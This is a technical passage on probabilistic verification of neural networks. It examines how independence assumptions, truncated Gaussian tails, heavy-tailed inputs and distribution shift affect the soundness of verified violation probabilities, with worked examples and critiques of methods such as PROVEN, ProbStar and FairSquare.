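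For Gaussian noise with a known covariance matrix Σ, Weng and colleagues don't need to assume that the input features are independent. The linear bound is then Gaussian with variance aΣaᵀ, which accounts for every correlation. They also cap the noise's standard deviation at a third of ε, so that most of the noise stays within the range where the bound holds. In their experiments, correlated and independent Gaussian noise gave almost the same certificates. For a 2-layer convolutional network with tanh activation, the certified ε was 0.14265 with correlated noise and 0.14261 with independent noise.

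This is weak evidence that correlation is harmless. Weng and colleagues say only that the covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, with limited standard deviations. If its correlations were weak or had mixed signs, their contributions to aΣaᵀ would mostly cancel, as in the last column of the table above.

### Correlated noise in images

Weng and colleagues name data quantization, input preprocessing and background noise as sources of random noise in real inputs. Preprocessing often makes the noise correlated. Most digital cameras record one colour per pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, so the noise in one reading ends up in several output values. Resizing and blurring an image also spread each reading over several pixels.

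Suppose each of the 100 features is the average of two adjacent raw readings, rescaled to variance 1, and the noise in the raw readings is independent and Gaussian. Neighbouring features then have a correlation of 0.5, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum is 100 + 2 × 99 × 0.5 = 199, the same as when every pair has a correlation of 0.01, so the violation probability is again 2.0 × 10⁻⁴.

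A change in lighting or exposure shifts the whole image at once, which is closer to the row with a correlation of 1. This may not matter for a classifier whose coefficients cancel a uniform shift in brightness. Repeated photographs of a fixed scene would show how strongly a particular camera's pixel errors are correlated, but not how the lighting varies in use.

### Independence inside the network

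Independent input features don't guarantee that every later step of a calculation is valid. Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, represent the distribution of each neuron by its characteristic function φ(t) = E[e^(itX)]. For a neuron that computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, they use

φ_y(t) = e^(itb) · φ₁(w₁t) · … · φₙ(wₙt).

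The derivation of Hoeffding's inequality also replaces an expectation of a product with a product of expectations. This step is valid in the first layer if the input features are independent, but it can fail in later layers because, as Wang and Tsiotras point out, neurons that share inputs are generally dependent.

Pilipovsky and colleagues also give a formula for the joint characteristic function of a whole layer. The formula does not require independence, but it is impractical because it needs a grid over all neurons at once. With 10,000 grid points per neuron, as in their example, a layer of ten neurons would need 10⁴⁰ points. They therefore treat each neuron separately, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of grid points.

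Pilipovsky and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random networks with two inputs and a hidden layer of ten neurons. For one network, they estimated the probability of a safe output at 23.6%, while 10,000 samples gave 27.9%. Sampling error explains only about half a percentage point of the difference. They attribute the method's errors to the resolution of the grid, but a finer grid would not remove an error caused by dependent neurons. The verdict was the same here because both estimates were below the required 95%.

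### Independence in box probabilities

Box-splitting methods, such as the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, rely on independence when they multiply one probability per feature to get the probability of a box. In the running example, this product is about 10⁻¹⁶ for the safe box in which every feature is at least −0.5. If all features are equal, the same box has a probability of 69%. The proof that the box is safe still holds, but the box is more than 10¹⁵ times as probable.

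Boetius and colleagues handle a correlated Gaussian input by attaching a linear function to the network, and this function depends on the covariance matrix. If someone enters zero for correlations that are really 0.01, the algorithm returns a guaranteed interval around the wrong probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. For features that aren't jointly Gaussian, such as those with a shared size and random signs, even the correct covariance matrix isn't enough to get the right probability.

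Their algorithm also accepts Bayesian networks, which describe dependence by giving each feature's distribution conditional on the features that influence it. Bayesian networks are useful for data about people, which a Gaussian rarely fits.

### Fairness verdicts that depend on the population model

The clearest experiment on the effect of dependence comes from fairness. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, tested FairSquare on programs that predict from census data whether a person's income is high. They counted a program as fair if it gave women a high-income prediction at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. They checked 13 programs (decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks) against three population models fitted to the same data:

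- independent variables,
- a Bayesian network,
- the same Bayesian network with an added inequality between two of the variables.

| Program | Independent variables | Bayesian network | Bayesian network with inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with 4, 16 and 44 conditions | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Linear classifiers with 3 and 4 inputs | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Linear classifier with 5 inputs | fair | unfair | undecided |
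| Decision tree with 14 conditions | fair | fair | fair |
| Two programs altered to favour women | fair | fair | fair |
| Neural networks with 2 inputs (1 and 2 hidden neurons) | fair | fair | fair |
| Linear classifier with 6 inputs, neural network with 3 inputs | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Under the independent model, FairSquare reached a verdict on 11 programs and found them all fair. It found six of them unfair under the Bayesian network. The programs and the marginals were the same or nearly so, since all the models came from one dataset, but the Bayesian network added dependence between variables.

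Albarghouthi and colleagues expected the first result and included the independent model as a trivial baseline. None of the decision trees uses a person's sex as an input. If sex is also independent of a tree's inputs, the tree must predict high income for men and women at the same rate, so the ratio is exactly 1. The independent model rules out the usual way such a program becomes unfair, which is through inputs correlated with sex.

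Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring program that reads only an applicant's college ranking and years of experience. In their population model, members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. The program never reads ethnicity, but FairSquare proves it unfair. When they multiply the weight on experience by five, FairSquare proves the new version fair under the same model.

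The verdict didn't change for the two neural networks that FairSquare could decide. This is reassuring only for those networks, which have two inputs each and were the least accurate of the 13 programs, at 65% and 67%. FairSquare ran out of time on the three-input network under all three models. Under the Bayesian network, it had narrowed the ratio only to between 0 and 5.24.

Assuming independence can also hide the benefit of changing an unfair program. Albarghouthi and colleagues altered a decision tree and a linear classifier that were unfair under both Bayesian networks, and the altered versions were fair under both networks and the independent model. An auditor using only the independent model would have declared both the original and altered versions fair.

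Boetius and colleagues later ran their algorithm on this benchmark's neural networks. In less than a minute, it solved instances that FairSquare couldn't solve in 15 minutes.

Sampling avoids the need for box probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents an algorithm that draws whole applicants from the population model, runs the program on each and stops once its estimates are accurate enough to decide whether the fairness property holds. The draws must be independent of each other, but the features of one applicant can depend on each other in any way. The paper also defines a fairness property that requires a model of dependence. It compares men with women whose college attendance is drawn as if they were men, while their other characteristics stay the same, to measure the effect of gender on hiring apart from its effect on education.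 If the population model made education independent of gender, drawing college attendance this way would change nothing.

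## What happens to the probability in the tails?

A Gaussian feature can take any value, but bound propagation needs a bounded region. Most verifiers therefore analyse the network only inside a region B, usually a box a few standard deviations wide. The tail mass τ is the probability that the input distribution P assigns to inputs outside B.

The margin g(x) = 1.5 + x − ReLU(x) from the first section shows why the region must be bounded. Between −k and k, the lowest straight line above ReLU(x) is (x + k)/2. At x = 0 this line is k/2 too high, so the bound gets looser as the interval gets wider. No straight line stays above ReLU(x) for every x, because it would need a slope of at least 1 far to the right and at most 0 far to the left. Linear bounds still work on an unbounded box if every neuron keeps the same sign throughout it, but few boxes in a large network have this property. Sampling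 methods such as SAVER avoid the problem because they don't require a bound over a region.

### Stating, adding or ignoring the tail mass

Truncation restricts P to B and rescales it so that its total probability is 1. If P_B is the truncated distribution, then

(1 − τ) P_B(U) ≤ P(U) ≤ (1 − τ) P_B(U) + τ.

The left side is the value of P(U) if no input outside B violates the specification, and the right side is its value if all of them do. A verifier can report P_B(U) and state that the result is for the truncated distribution. It can also report both sides of the inequality, which adds the tail mass to the upper bound. Or it can present P_B(U) as P(U), which is unsound.

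For the margin above, violations occur when x is below −1.5. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the violation probability is 6.7%. On the box from −1 to 1, the network is provably safe, so P_B(U) is 0, but the tail mass is 32%. On the box from −3 to 3, the inequality bounds P(U) between 6.5% and 6.8%.

With many features, a box of three standard deviations leaves out much more. The table gives the tail mass for independent Gaussian features.

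| Box, in standard deviations | 5 features | 100 features | 784 features | 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 1.3% | 24% | 88% | 99.98% |
| ±4 | 0.03% | 0.63% | 4.8% | 18% |
| ±5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.045% | 0.18% |
| ±6 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the running example with 100 features, truncating each feature at three standard deviations lowers the violation probability from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, so ignoring the tail would understate the risk by a third. Adding the tail's probability instead gives an upper bound of 24%, about 800,000 times the true value. Nearly all inputs in the tail are safe, because one feature at 3.1 standard deviations hardly changes the sum, but a verifier that never analysed them can't count them as safe.

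Widening the box to ±6.5 standard deviations reduces the tail mass to 8 × 10⁻⁹, which adds less than 3% to the bound. This has no drawback in the running example because the margin is linear. In a nonlinear network, a wider box loosens the linear bounds, so the verifier has to split the box into more pieces.

A truncated Gaussian sometimes describes the inputs better than a Gaussian does, because a pixel can't be darker than black and a sensor has a largest reading. But a sensor that saturates clips its readings, which moves the tail mass onto the limits of the box, whereas truncation spreads it over the interior. A network that fails only when a sensor reads its maximum therefore has a violation probability of zero under the truncated distribution and a positive one under the clipped distribution.

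For ACAS Xu, *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) gives each input a standard Gaussian distribution truncated to the range from −100 to 100. The probability outside this range is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the truncation has no practical effect. The method can use such a wide range because it estimates probabilities by sampling and doesn't have to bound the network over the whole box.

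### PROVEN's three-sigma rule

PROVEN's certificate depends on a linear lower bound on the margin, which bound propagation proves only for images in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. For Gaussian noise, Weng and colleagues nevertheless include noise outside that range when they compute the probability that the linear bound is positive. They write this formula with an approximation sign, whereas their formula for bounded noise is an inequality.

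In a remark, Weng and colleagues address the gap by limiting the variance so that "99.7% of the density" lies within the allowed range, and call this the three-sigma rule. The published conference version keeps the remark.

The 99.7% figure is correct for one pixel. A digit image has 784 pixels, and if their noise is independent, all of them stay within three standard deviations with probability 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or 12%. For a CIFAR image, with 3,072 values, the probability is 0.025%. So if the box extends exactly three standard deviations, the linear bound is unproven for 88% of noisy digit images and nearly all noisy CIFAR images. By Šidák's inequality, jointly Gaussian noise with any correlations stays inside the box at least as often as independent noise. If all pixels move together, the probability is 99.7% again.

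The experiments differ slightly from the rule because the box is wider than three standard deviations. Weng and colleagues cap the standard deviation at a third of the worst-case ε, then search for a larger ε. The table shows how much wider the box is for four of their networks, with the standard deviation at its cap and ε averaged over the test images.

| Network | Worst-case ε | Certified ε at 99.99% | Box, in standard deviations | Independent noise inside the box |
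|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2-layer convolutional, tanh | 0.0331 | 0.14265 | ±12.9 | practically 100% |
| Digits, 2-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.04565 | 0.06975 | ±4.6 | 99.6% |
| Digits, residual network | 0.01751 | 0.01868 | ±3.2 | 34% |
| CIFAR, 5-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.00402 | 0.00465 | ±3.5 | 20% |

A 99.99% certificate allows a total risk of 0.01%. The tail mass is negligible for the tanh network but exceeds 0.01% for the other three, so their certificates don't follow from the proof. In the table, the noise stays at a third of the worst-case ε while the box around it grows, so a larger certified ε does not mean that the network tolerates more Gaussian noise.

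One could repair the certificate by adding the tail mass to the bound and widening the box until the total is small enough. With 784 pixels, the box must extend ±5.4 standard deviations in each pixel to leave out only 0.005% of the probability, and the linear bound can then contribute at most the remaining 0.005%.

A finer argument would probably show that many of the certificates are nearly right. The linear bound can fail only if the sum entering some neuron leaves the interval that bound propagation computed for it. That interval allows for every pixel moving by ε in the worst direction, and independent noise rarely brings the sum close to either end. If a neuron in the first layer gives all 784 pixels weights of the same size, and the noise has a standard deviation of ε/3, the ends of the interval are 84 standard deviations from the sum's mean. Adding up the probability of leaving the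 interval over all neurons would give a rigorous bound on the probability that the linear bound fails, perhaps a very small one. Weng and colleagues don't make this argument, so their proof for Gaussian noise covers only the draws inside the box.

### ProbStars and ACAS Xu

In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues state that their tool estimates violation probabilities "under truncated Gaussian inputs distribution". It represents the inputs as a ProbStar, which consists of a centre c, a matrix V, a vector α of Gaussian variables and a set of linear constraints Cα ≤ d. An input is x = c + Vα, and the constraints keep it within the region under study.

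The tool passes this set through the network as follows:

1. A linear layer changes only c and V.
2. At a ReLU neuron whose sign is undecided, the tool splits the set in two and adds a constraint on α to each half.
3. At the output, it keeps the parts of each set that violate the specification, which adds further constraints on α.
4. It adds up the probabilities of these parts.

The result also gives bounds for the untruncated Gaussian. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the probability of a ProbStar as Pr(Cα ≤ d), where α has an untruncated Gaussian distribution. The total for the unsafe parts is therefore the Gaussian probability of violations inside the box, which is a lower bound on P(U). Adding the Gaussian probability outside the box gives an upper bound.

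On ACAS Xu, the ProbStar experiments centre a Gaussian on the middle of each input's range and set its standard deviation to a sixth of the range, so the limits are three standard deviations from the mean. With five inputs, the input box holds 0.9973⁵ = 98.66% of the probability and the tails hold the other 1.34%. For property 2, which concerns distant and much slower aircraft, the exact version of the method gives a violation probability of 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ on network 1-6. The probability in the tails is about 700 times larger, so the violation probability under the untruncated Gaussian is only bounded between 0.002% and 1.34%. On properties 3 and 4, worst-case verification proves the tested networks safe throughout the box, so the violation probability is exactly zero for the truncated distribution, but the upper bound for the untruncated one is still 1.34%.

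The truncated result is more sensible for this benchmark, because the box contains the encounters to which the property applies, and the Gaussian came from the limits of the box, not from flight data. Other properties cover aircraft closer than the box allows. For the same property, an early version of Boetius and colleagues' *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a uniform distribution on the encounters that the property covers and gives all other points zero probability. The shape of the distribution inside the box still matters. In the one-input example on the range from −3 to 3, the truncated Gaussian gives a violation probability of 6.6% and the uniform distribution gives 25%.

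Even for the truncated distribution, the figure of 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ is less exact than it looks. When other researchers reran the exact method on a laptop, they got three different values:

| Run | Violation probability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,424 s |
| Rerun on 8 cores | 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,614 s |
| Rerun on 4 cores | 6.76 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,045 s |
| Rerun on 1 core | 7.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,542 s |

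The number of cores should not affect an exact result, but the highest value is 2.8 times the lowest. The method propagates the sets exactly but only estimates the Gaussian probability of each one. An error of this size matters when checking whether the truncated violation probability is below 10⁻⁵. It hardly matters for the untruncated Gaussian, because the differences are less than a thousandth of the tail mass.

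Truncation matters more when the computed probability is very small. Tran also analyses a network that controls a car's distance from the car in front. The probability that the car comes too close within ten time steps, and stays too close for the next five, is between 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ and 3.41 × 10⁻⁹. Tran writes this as a probability given the initial set X₀. For an untruncated Gaussian, an equally narrow interval would require the initial set to extend about 6.6 standard deviations either side of the mean, even if only one variable were uncertain.

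### Starting from 99.999% of the probability

Li and colleagues' regression-tree method starts with a bounded region that holds nearly all of the Gaussian's probability, "e.g. > 99.999%". For five independent inputs, this takes a box of about ±4.75 standard deviations. Like Boetius and colleagues, they count everything undecided towards the upper bound on violations, and they treat everything outside the starting region as undecided. The interval is therefore sound for the untruncated Gaussian without a separate step to add the tail mass.

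The starting region also limits the precision. If it leaves out a probability of 10⁻⁵, the final interval is at least 10⁻⁵ wide, however finely the method splits the rest. Such an interval can show that a violation probability is below 0.1%, but not that it is below 10⁻⁶. In the running example, the best possible upper bound would be about 1.03 × 10⁻⁵, or 36 times the true value. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm narrows the interval to any width ε the user chooses, but this holds only if the starting region leaves out less than ε.

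The reported intervals for ACAS Xu are 1.5% to 7.6% wide across nine networks, much wider than 10⁻⁵. This is partly because the method stops once every undecided box has a probability below 10⁻⁵, even if many such boxes remain.

The results also suggest that the experiments used a smaller starting region. On networks with tanh activation, the two narrowest intervals for the probability of safety run from 98.65% to 100% and from 98.64% to 100%. A box of ±3 standard deviations in five inputs holds 98.66% of the probability, and none of the ACAS Xu lower bounds exceeds this. If the experiments started from such a box, almost the whole width of those two intervals is probability outside it. Further splitting would then not narrow them noticeably, but a wider starting region could.

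### Tails of the wrong shape

Adding the tail mass makes a bound sound for the assumed distribution P, but the tail mass is computed from P. If P is Gaussian and the real tails are heavier, the verifier adds too little.

The multivariate Student t distribution is a common model for heavy tails. A sample from the version with 3 degrees of freedom consists of 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers, all divided by the same random number, which is the square root of the sum of squares of three more standard Gaussians. Every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the features are uncorrelated, as in the original running example. But when the divisor is small, all 100 features are scaled up together.

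The features still add up to a number with standard deviation 10. Its distribution is now 10/√3 times a Student t variable with 3 degrees of freedom, which the report writes as t₃. The violation probability is therefore

Pr(t₃ < −5√3) = 1.6 × 10⁻³,

compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the Gaussian. More degrees of freedom bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian.

| Distribution of the 100 features (same means and covariances) | Violation probability | Multiple of the Gaussian figure |
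|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 400 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 5,600 |

Part of the increase comes from the shared divisor, which makes the features dependent. If the 100 features are independent but have the same t₃ marginals, the violation probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. That is still about 700 times the Gaussian probability, because a single feature near −50 is enough to cause a violation. With Gaussian features, the sum can get that low only if many features are slightly low at once.

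A starting region chosen for a Gaussian can also leave out far more probability when the tails are heavy. A box of ±4.75 standard deviations in five features leaves out 10⁻⁵ of the probability under a Gaussian. If the marginals are t₃ with the same variances, it leaves out between 0.4% and 1.9%, depending on how the features depend on each other. A verifier that assumes a Gaussian would still allow only 10⁻⁵ for inputs outside the box.

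The most extreme case in the table, with 3 degrees of freedom, would be detectable in recorded data. A feature lies more than three standard deviations from its mean in 1.4% of inputs, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian, so 10,000 inputs would contain about 140 such values instead of 27. With 30 degrees of freedom, each feature's cumulative distribution function differs from the Gaussian one by at most about 0.005. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 10,000 inputs would usually miss a difference that small, although the violation probability is 25 times the Gaussian figure.

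A better check averages all 100 squared features for each recorded input. Under the independent Gaussian model, this average has a standard deviation of 0.14 across inputs. Under the Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is 0.31, because the shared divisor makes some inputs noisier than others. A few hundred inputs are enough to see the difference. The check would detect heavy tails less easily if the features were independent, because their large values would occur in different inputs and mostly average out.

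## What survives if the real distribution differs from the assumed one?

Distribution shift is a difference between the assumed input distribution P and the distribution Q of the inputs the network receives in use. A guaranteed interval such as the one Li and colleagues compute constrains Q(U) only if the size of the shift is also limited, and the constraint depends on how that size is measured. Below, p is the violation probability P(U), which is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ in the running example.

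### Measures that compare densities

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A violation is an event, so if the distance is at most τ,

Q(U) ≤ p + τ.

In the running example, a distance of 0.01 allows a violation probability of about 1%.

A limit on the density ratio is much stricter. If no input is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then Q(U) is at most M·p, which is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ for M = 10. This limit has to hold at every input, including the rarest ones.

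Two common divergences limit the ratio only on average. If r(x) is the density of Q at x divided by the density of P, the chi-squared divergence is the average of (r − 1)² under P, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln r under Q. Neither can grow when an observer discards everything about an input except whether it violates the specification. With q = Q(U), a limit C on the chi-squared divergence and a limit D on the Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore imply

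(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ C,

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

The chi-squared inequality gives q ≤ p + √(C·p(1 − p)), which is an upper bound of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ for C = 1. The Kullback–Leibler inequality has no closed-form solution for q, but a binary search gives an upper bound of 1.05% for D = 0.1. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) applies the same rule to any measure of distribution shift that averages a convex function of the density ratio.

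Given only p and one of these limits, no better bound is possible. The worst Q multiplies the density of every unsafe input by the same factor and scales down the density of the safe inputs to compensate. A natural change in the inputs is unlikely to raise the density of only the unsafe inputs, but an opponent who chooses the inputs might.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q. Imagine pairing each draw X from P with a draw Y from Q so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible. The Wasserstein-2 distance w is the square root of that average. It limits the violation probability as follows:

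1. Pick any distance r.
2. If Y is unsafe, then either X lies within r of the unsafe set or the pair is more than r apart.
3. At most a fraction w²/r² of the pairs can be more than r apart, because otherwise the average squared distance would exceed w².

So Q(U) is at most the probability, under P, of lying within r of the unsafe set, plus w²/r². In the running example, an input's distance from the unsafe set is its margin divided by 10, so an input lies within r of the set when a standard Gaussian variable falls below r − 5. For w = 0.1, the bound is smallest at r ≈ 1.9, where it is 0.37%. The exact worst case is 0.27%, which occurs when Q is P with the nearest 0.27% of inputs moved just across the boundary.

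Here p alone is not enough to bound the violation probability. If half of all inputs lay just outside the unsafe set, p could be tiny and a very small Wasserstein shift could still raise the violation probability to 50%. We also need to bound the probability that an input lies near the unsafe set, which a verifier can do by checking a stricter specification. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, every input within r of the unsafe set has a margin below L·r, so it is sufficient to bound the probability of a margin that small. In the running example, L is 10. For deep networks, the provable value of L is often so large that the resulting bound is useless, and *CalPro* (2026), a paper on predicting protein structures, calls such arguments "vacuous for deep networks".

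### Why small probabilities are the most fragile

The table compares the running example with a network whose violation probability under P is 5%. For the Wasserstein row, the second network has the same linear margin as the running example, except that the constant is 16.45 instead of 50.

| Measure of the shift | Limit | Bound on Q(U) if p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Bound on Q(U) if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
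| Total variation | 0.01 | 1.0% | 6% |
| Density ratio | 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 27% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.1 | 1.05% | 17% |
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.1 | 0.37% | 17% |

The 5% probability of an unsafe input can grow by a factor of between 1.2 and 10, depending on the limit placed on the difference between the distributions. The much smaller probability can grow by a factor of 10 under a density-ratio limit, about 1,900 under the chi-squared limit, and about 35,000 under total variation. The total variation factor is so large because moving 1% of the probability into the unsafe set changes the distribution by the same total variation distance whether the set started with 5% or almost nothing.

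This limits the value of further verification. If an engineer reduces the network's violation probability p under P from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹², the total variation bound stays at 1%, and the Kullback–Leibler bound falls only from 1.05% to 0.47%. The chi-squared bound is proportional to √p, so it falls by a factor of about 500 while p falls by a factor of nearly 300,000. Only the density-ratio bound falls in proportion to p.

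### Inputs that P rules out

If Q gives positive probability to a region where P gives none, the density ratio and both divergences are infinite. The region could be entirely unsafe without changing P(U), so the verified probability doesn't measure safety there. Total variation still gives a bound, but only by counting the whole region as unsafe.

Suppose a verifier truncates the 100 Gaussian features at three standard deviations, while the real features have the full Gaussian distribution. The total variation distance is then the tail mass, 24%, and the inequality adds it to the bound, as a careful verifier would have done anyway. The opposite mistake is nearly harmless: if the assumed distribution P is the full Gaussian and the real inputs are truncated, the density ratio is at most 1.31, and the violation probability is at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. When in doubt, it is safer to assume a distribution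 that covers too much than one that covers too little.

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) prefer the Wasserstein distance because, they argue, divergences become infinite or reach their maximum when the two distributions do not cover the same inputs. This claim is too strong for total variation, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when the distributions do not overlap at all. That does happen with the image generators described earlier, because their outputs lie on a thin surface that a noisy camera image almost never hits. The Wasserstein distance between generated and real images can still be small, because each real image may have a generated one close by.

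### A drifting mean

A known kind of shift usually raises the probability of a violation far less than the worst possible shift of the same distance would. Suppose the mean of every feature in the running example falls by 0.1 standard deviations, perhaps because a sensor has drifted. The sum then has mean −10 and still has standard deviation 10, so a violation is four standard deviations away instead of five. Its probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times the original figure. If every mean falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the probability is 1.3 × 10⁻³, about 4,700 times the original.

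The next table gives the distance between P and Q for each of these shifts, and the bound that follows from p and that distance.

| | Every mean lower by 0.1 | Every mean lower by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True violation probability | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Bound from chi-squared | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ (divergence 1.7) | 0.39% (divergence 54) |
| Bound from Kullback–Leibler | 4.5% (divergence 0.5) | 16% (divergence 2) |
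| Bound from Wasserstein-2 | 13% (distance 1) | 39% (distance 2) |
| Bound from total variation | 38% (distance 0.38) | 68% (distance 0.68) |
| Bound from density ratio | none (ratio unlimited) | none (ratio unlimited) |

The distances are large because small shifts in 100 features add up. A shift of 0.1 in one mean adds only 0.005 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but 100 such shifts add 0.5. The distances also don't depend on the direction of the shifts. If half of the means rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, every distance is the same as in the table, but the violation probability remains unchanged at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

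A density-ratio limit can mislead in the same way. Suppose every feature has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of the assumed 1, which lowers the violation probability to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Values near the mean are then slightly more likely than assumed for each of the 100 features, so the density ratio there is 0.9⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. Multiplying the assumed violation probability by this ratio gives an upper bound of 1.1%.

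Describing the expected shift directly, for instance as a range for each mean, is therefore much better than bounding a general distance between the assumed and real distributions. Some verifiers accept a set of distributions defined this way as input, as the next section describes.

### Certificates for accuracy under shift

Researchers have mostly tested bounds of this kind on the accuracy of classifiers. The mathematics is the same, with "the classifier is wrong" as the violation. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift by the Hellinger distance H, which compares the square roots of the two densities and lies between 0 and 1. If the error rate under P is e and H is at most ρ, they prove that the error rate under Q is at most

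e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(s·e(1 − e)) + s(1 − 2e), where s = ρ²(2 − ρ²),

provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. The proof uses nothing about the classifier except its error rate, so it works for networks of any size.

Weber and colleagues estimate e from samples and adjust the formula so that it holds with 99% confidence. They computed certificates for an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and for language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. They believe these are the first useful certificates for networks this large. They also compared the certificates with actual losses under 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies of two datasets, and the certificates held. The gap between certified and actual losses was clear, partly because random changes rarely produce the worst case.

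The bound was quite tight in another of their tests. They trained a classifier on digits whose colour gave away the answer, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, the certified error rate exactly equals the true error rate, which is the share of swapped digits. The bound is tight here because the shift is nearly the worst possible, replacing part of the data with inputs on which the classifier fails.

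Changes in class frequencies are milder. Suppose a rare class grows from 10% to 20% of the inputs while the inputs within each class stay the same, which gives a Hellinger distance of 0.10. If the original error rate was 5%, the certified upper bound after the shift is 13%, although the true rate could at most double to 10%. If the original violation probability was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the bound is 2.0%, although the true probability could at most double to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which arises because the bound must also hold for every other kind of shift within the same Hellinger distance.

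Kumar and colleagues certify accuracy under a Wasserstein shift without needing to know how fast the network's output can change. They add random noise to each input before passing it to the network. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs then have overlapping distributions, and the accuracy on the two inputs can differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. Averaging over all inputs bounds the change in overall accuracy. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each feature and a Wasserstein-1 distance of ε (the average distance moved, not squared), the accuracy changes by at most erf(ε/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function.

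In the running example, adding noise with σ = 1 widens the sum, which raises the violation probability under P about 700-fold, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. A shift of ε = 0.1 can then add at most 4.0 percentage points to this probability. The certificate applies only to the network with the added noise.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with changed colours, measuring distance by how strongly each colour channel was rescaled instead of by pixel differences. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples, at 99.9% confidence, took about 25 seconds. When the added randomness was to keep one colour channel at random, they certified an accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. The guarantee can cover any size of shift only because the shift doesn't change the network's input. It only rescales each channel, and normalising every image to the same maximum brightness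 undoes the rescaling of the one channel that is kept.

Both certificates date from 2022 and concern error rates of several percent or more. Neither can guarantee a very small violation probability unless the shift is tiny. When p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the Hellinger distance must be below about 0.0003 to keep the bound below 10⁻⁶. The Wasserstein certificate is even stricter, because a shift of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times the noise's standard deviation adds 10⁻⁶ to the bound.

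### Conformal prediction and sampled reachable sets

Much of the recent work concerns control systems and aims to find a reachable set, a region that contains the system's future states with high probability. A popular tool is conformal prediction, which gives a guarantee from a sample without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. The user computes a score for each sampled case, such as the error of a prediction. With 10,000 cases, the 9,501st smallest score is a threshold that a new case will not exceed with probability at least 95%, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the sample. For a network with a margin, the score can be the negative of the margin. If the threshold is then below zero, the violation probability is at most 5%.

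*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses this approach for networks that label every pixel of an image. Its guarantee covers new inputs drawn from the sampled distribution, and the total variation inequality extends it to shifted inputs. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to an optimisation algorithm, proves that a shift of at most ρ lowers the guaranteed probability from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ. That probability is an average over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn. For the sample actually drawn, the guarantee is weaker by an extra term for confidence, which is 1.9 percentage points with 10,000 calibration cases and 99.9% confidence.

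Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh allow for distribution shift when they set the conformal threshold. They train a small network to predict the trajectories of a simulated system. A worst-case verifier finds every trajectory the network can predict from the allowed starting states, and conformal prediction then widens that set to cover the network's errors. To allow for a total variation distance of τ between the distributions of simulated and real errors, they set the threshold for a coverage probability higher by τ.

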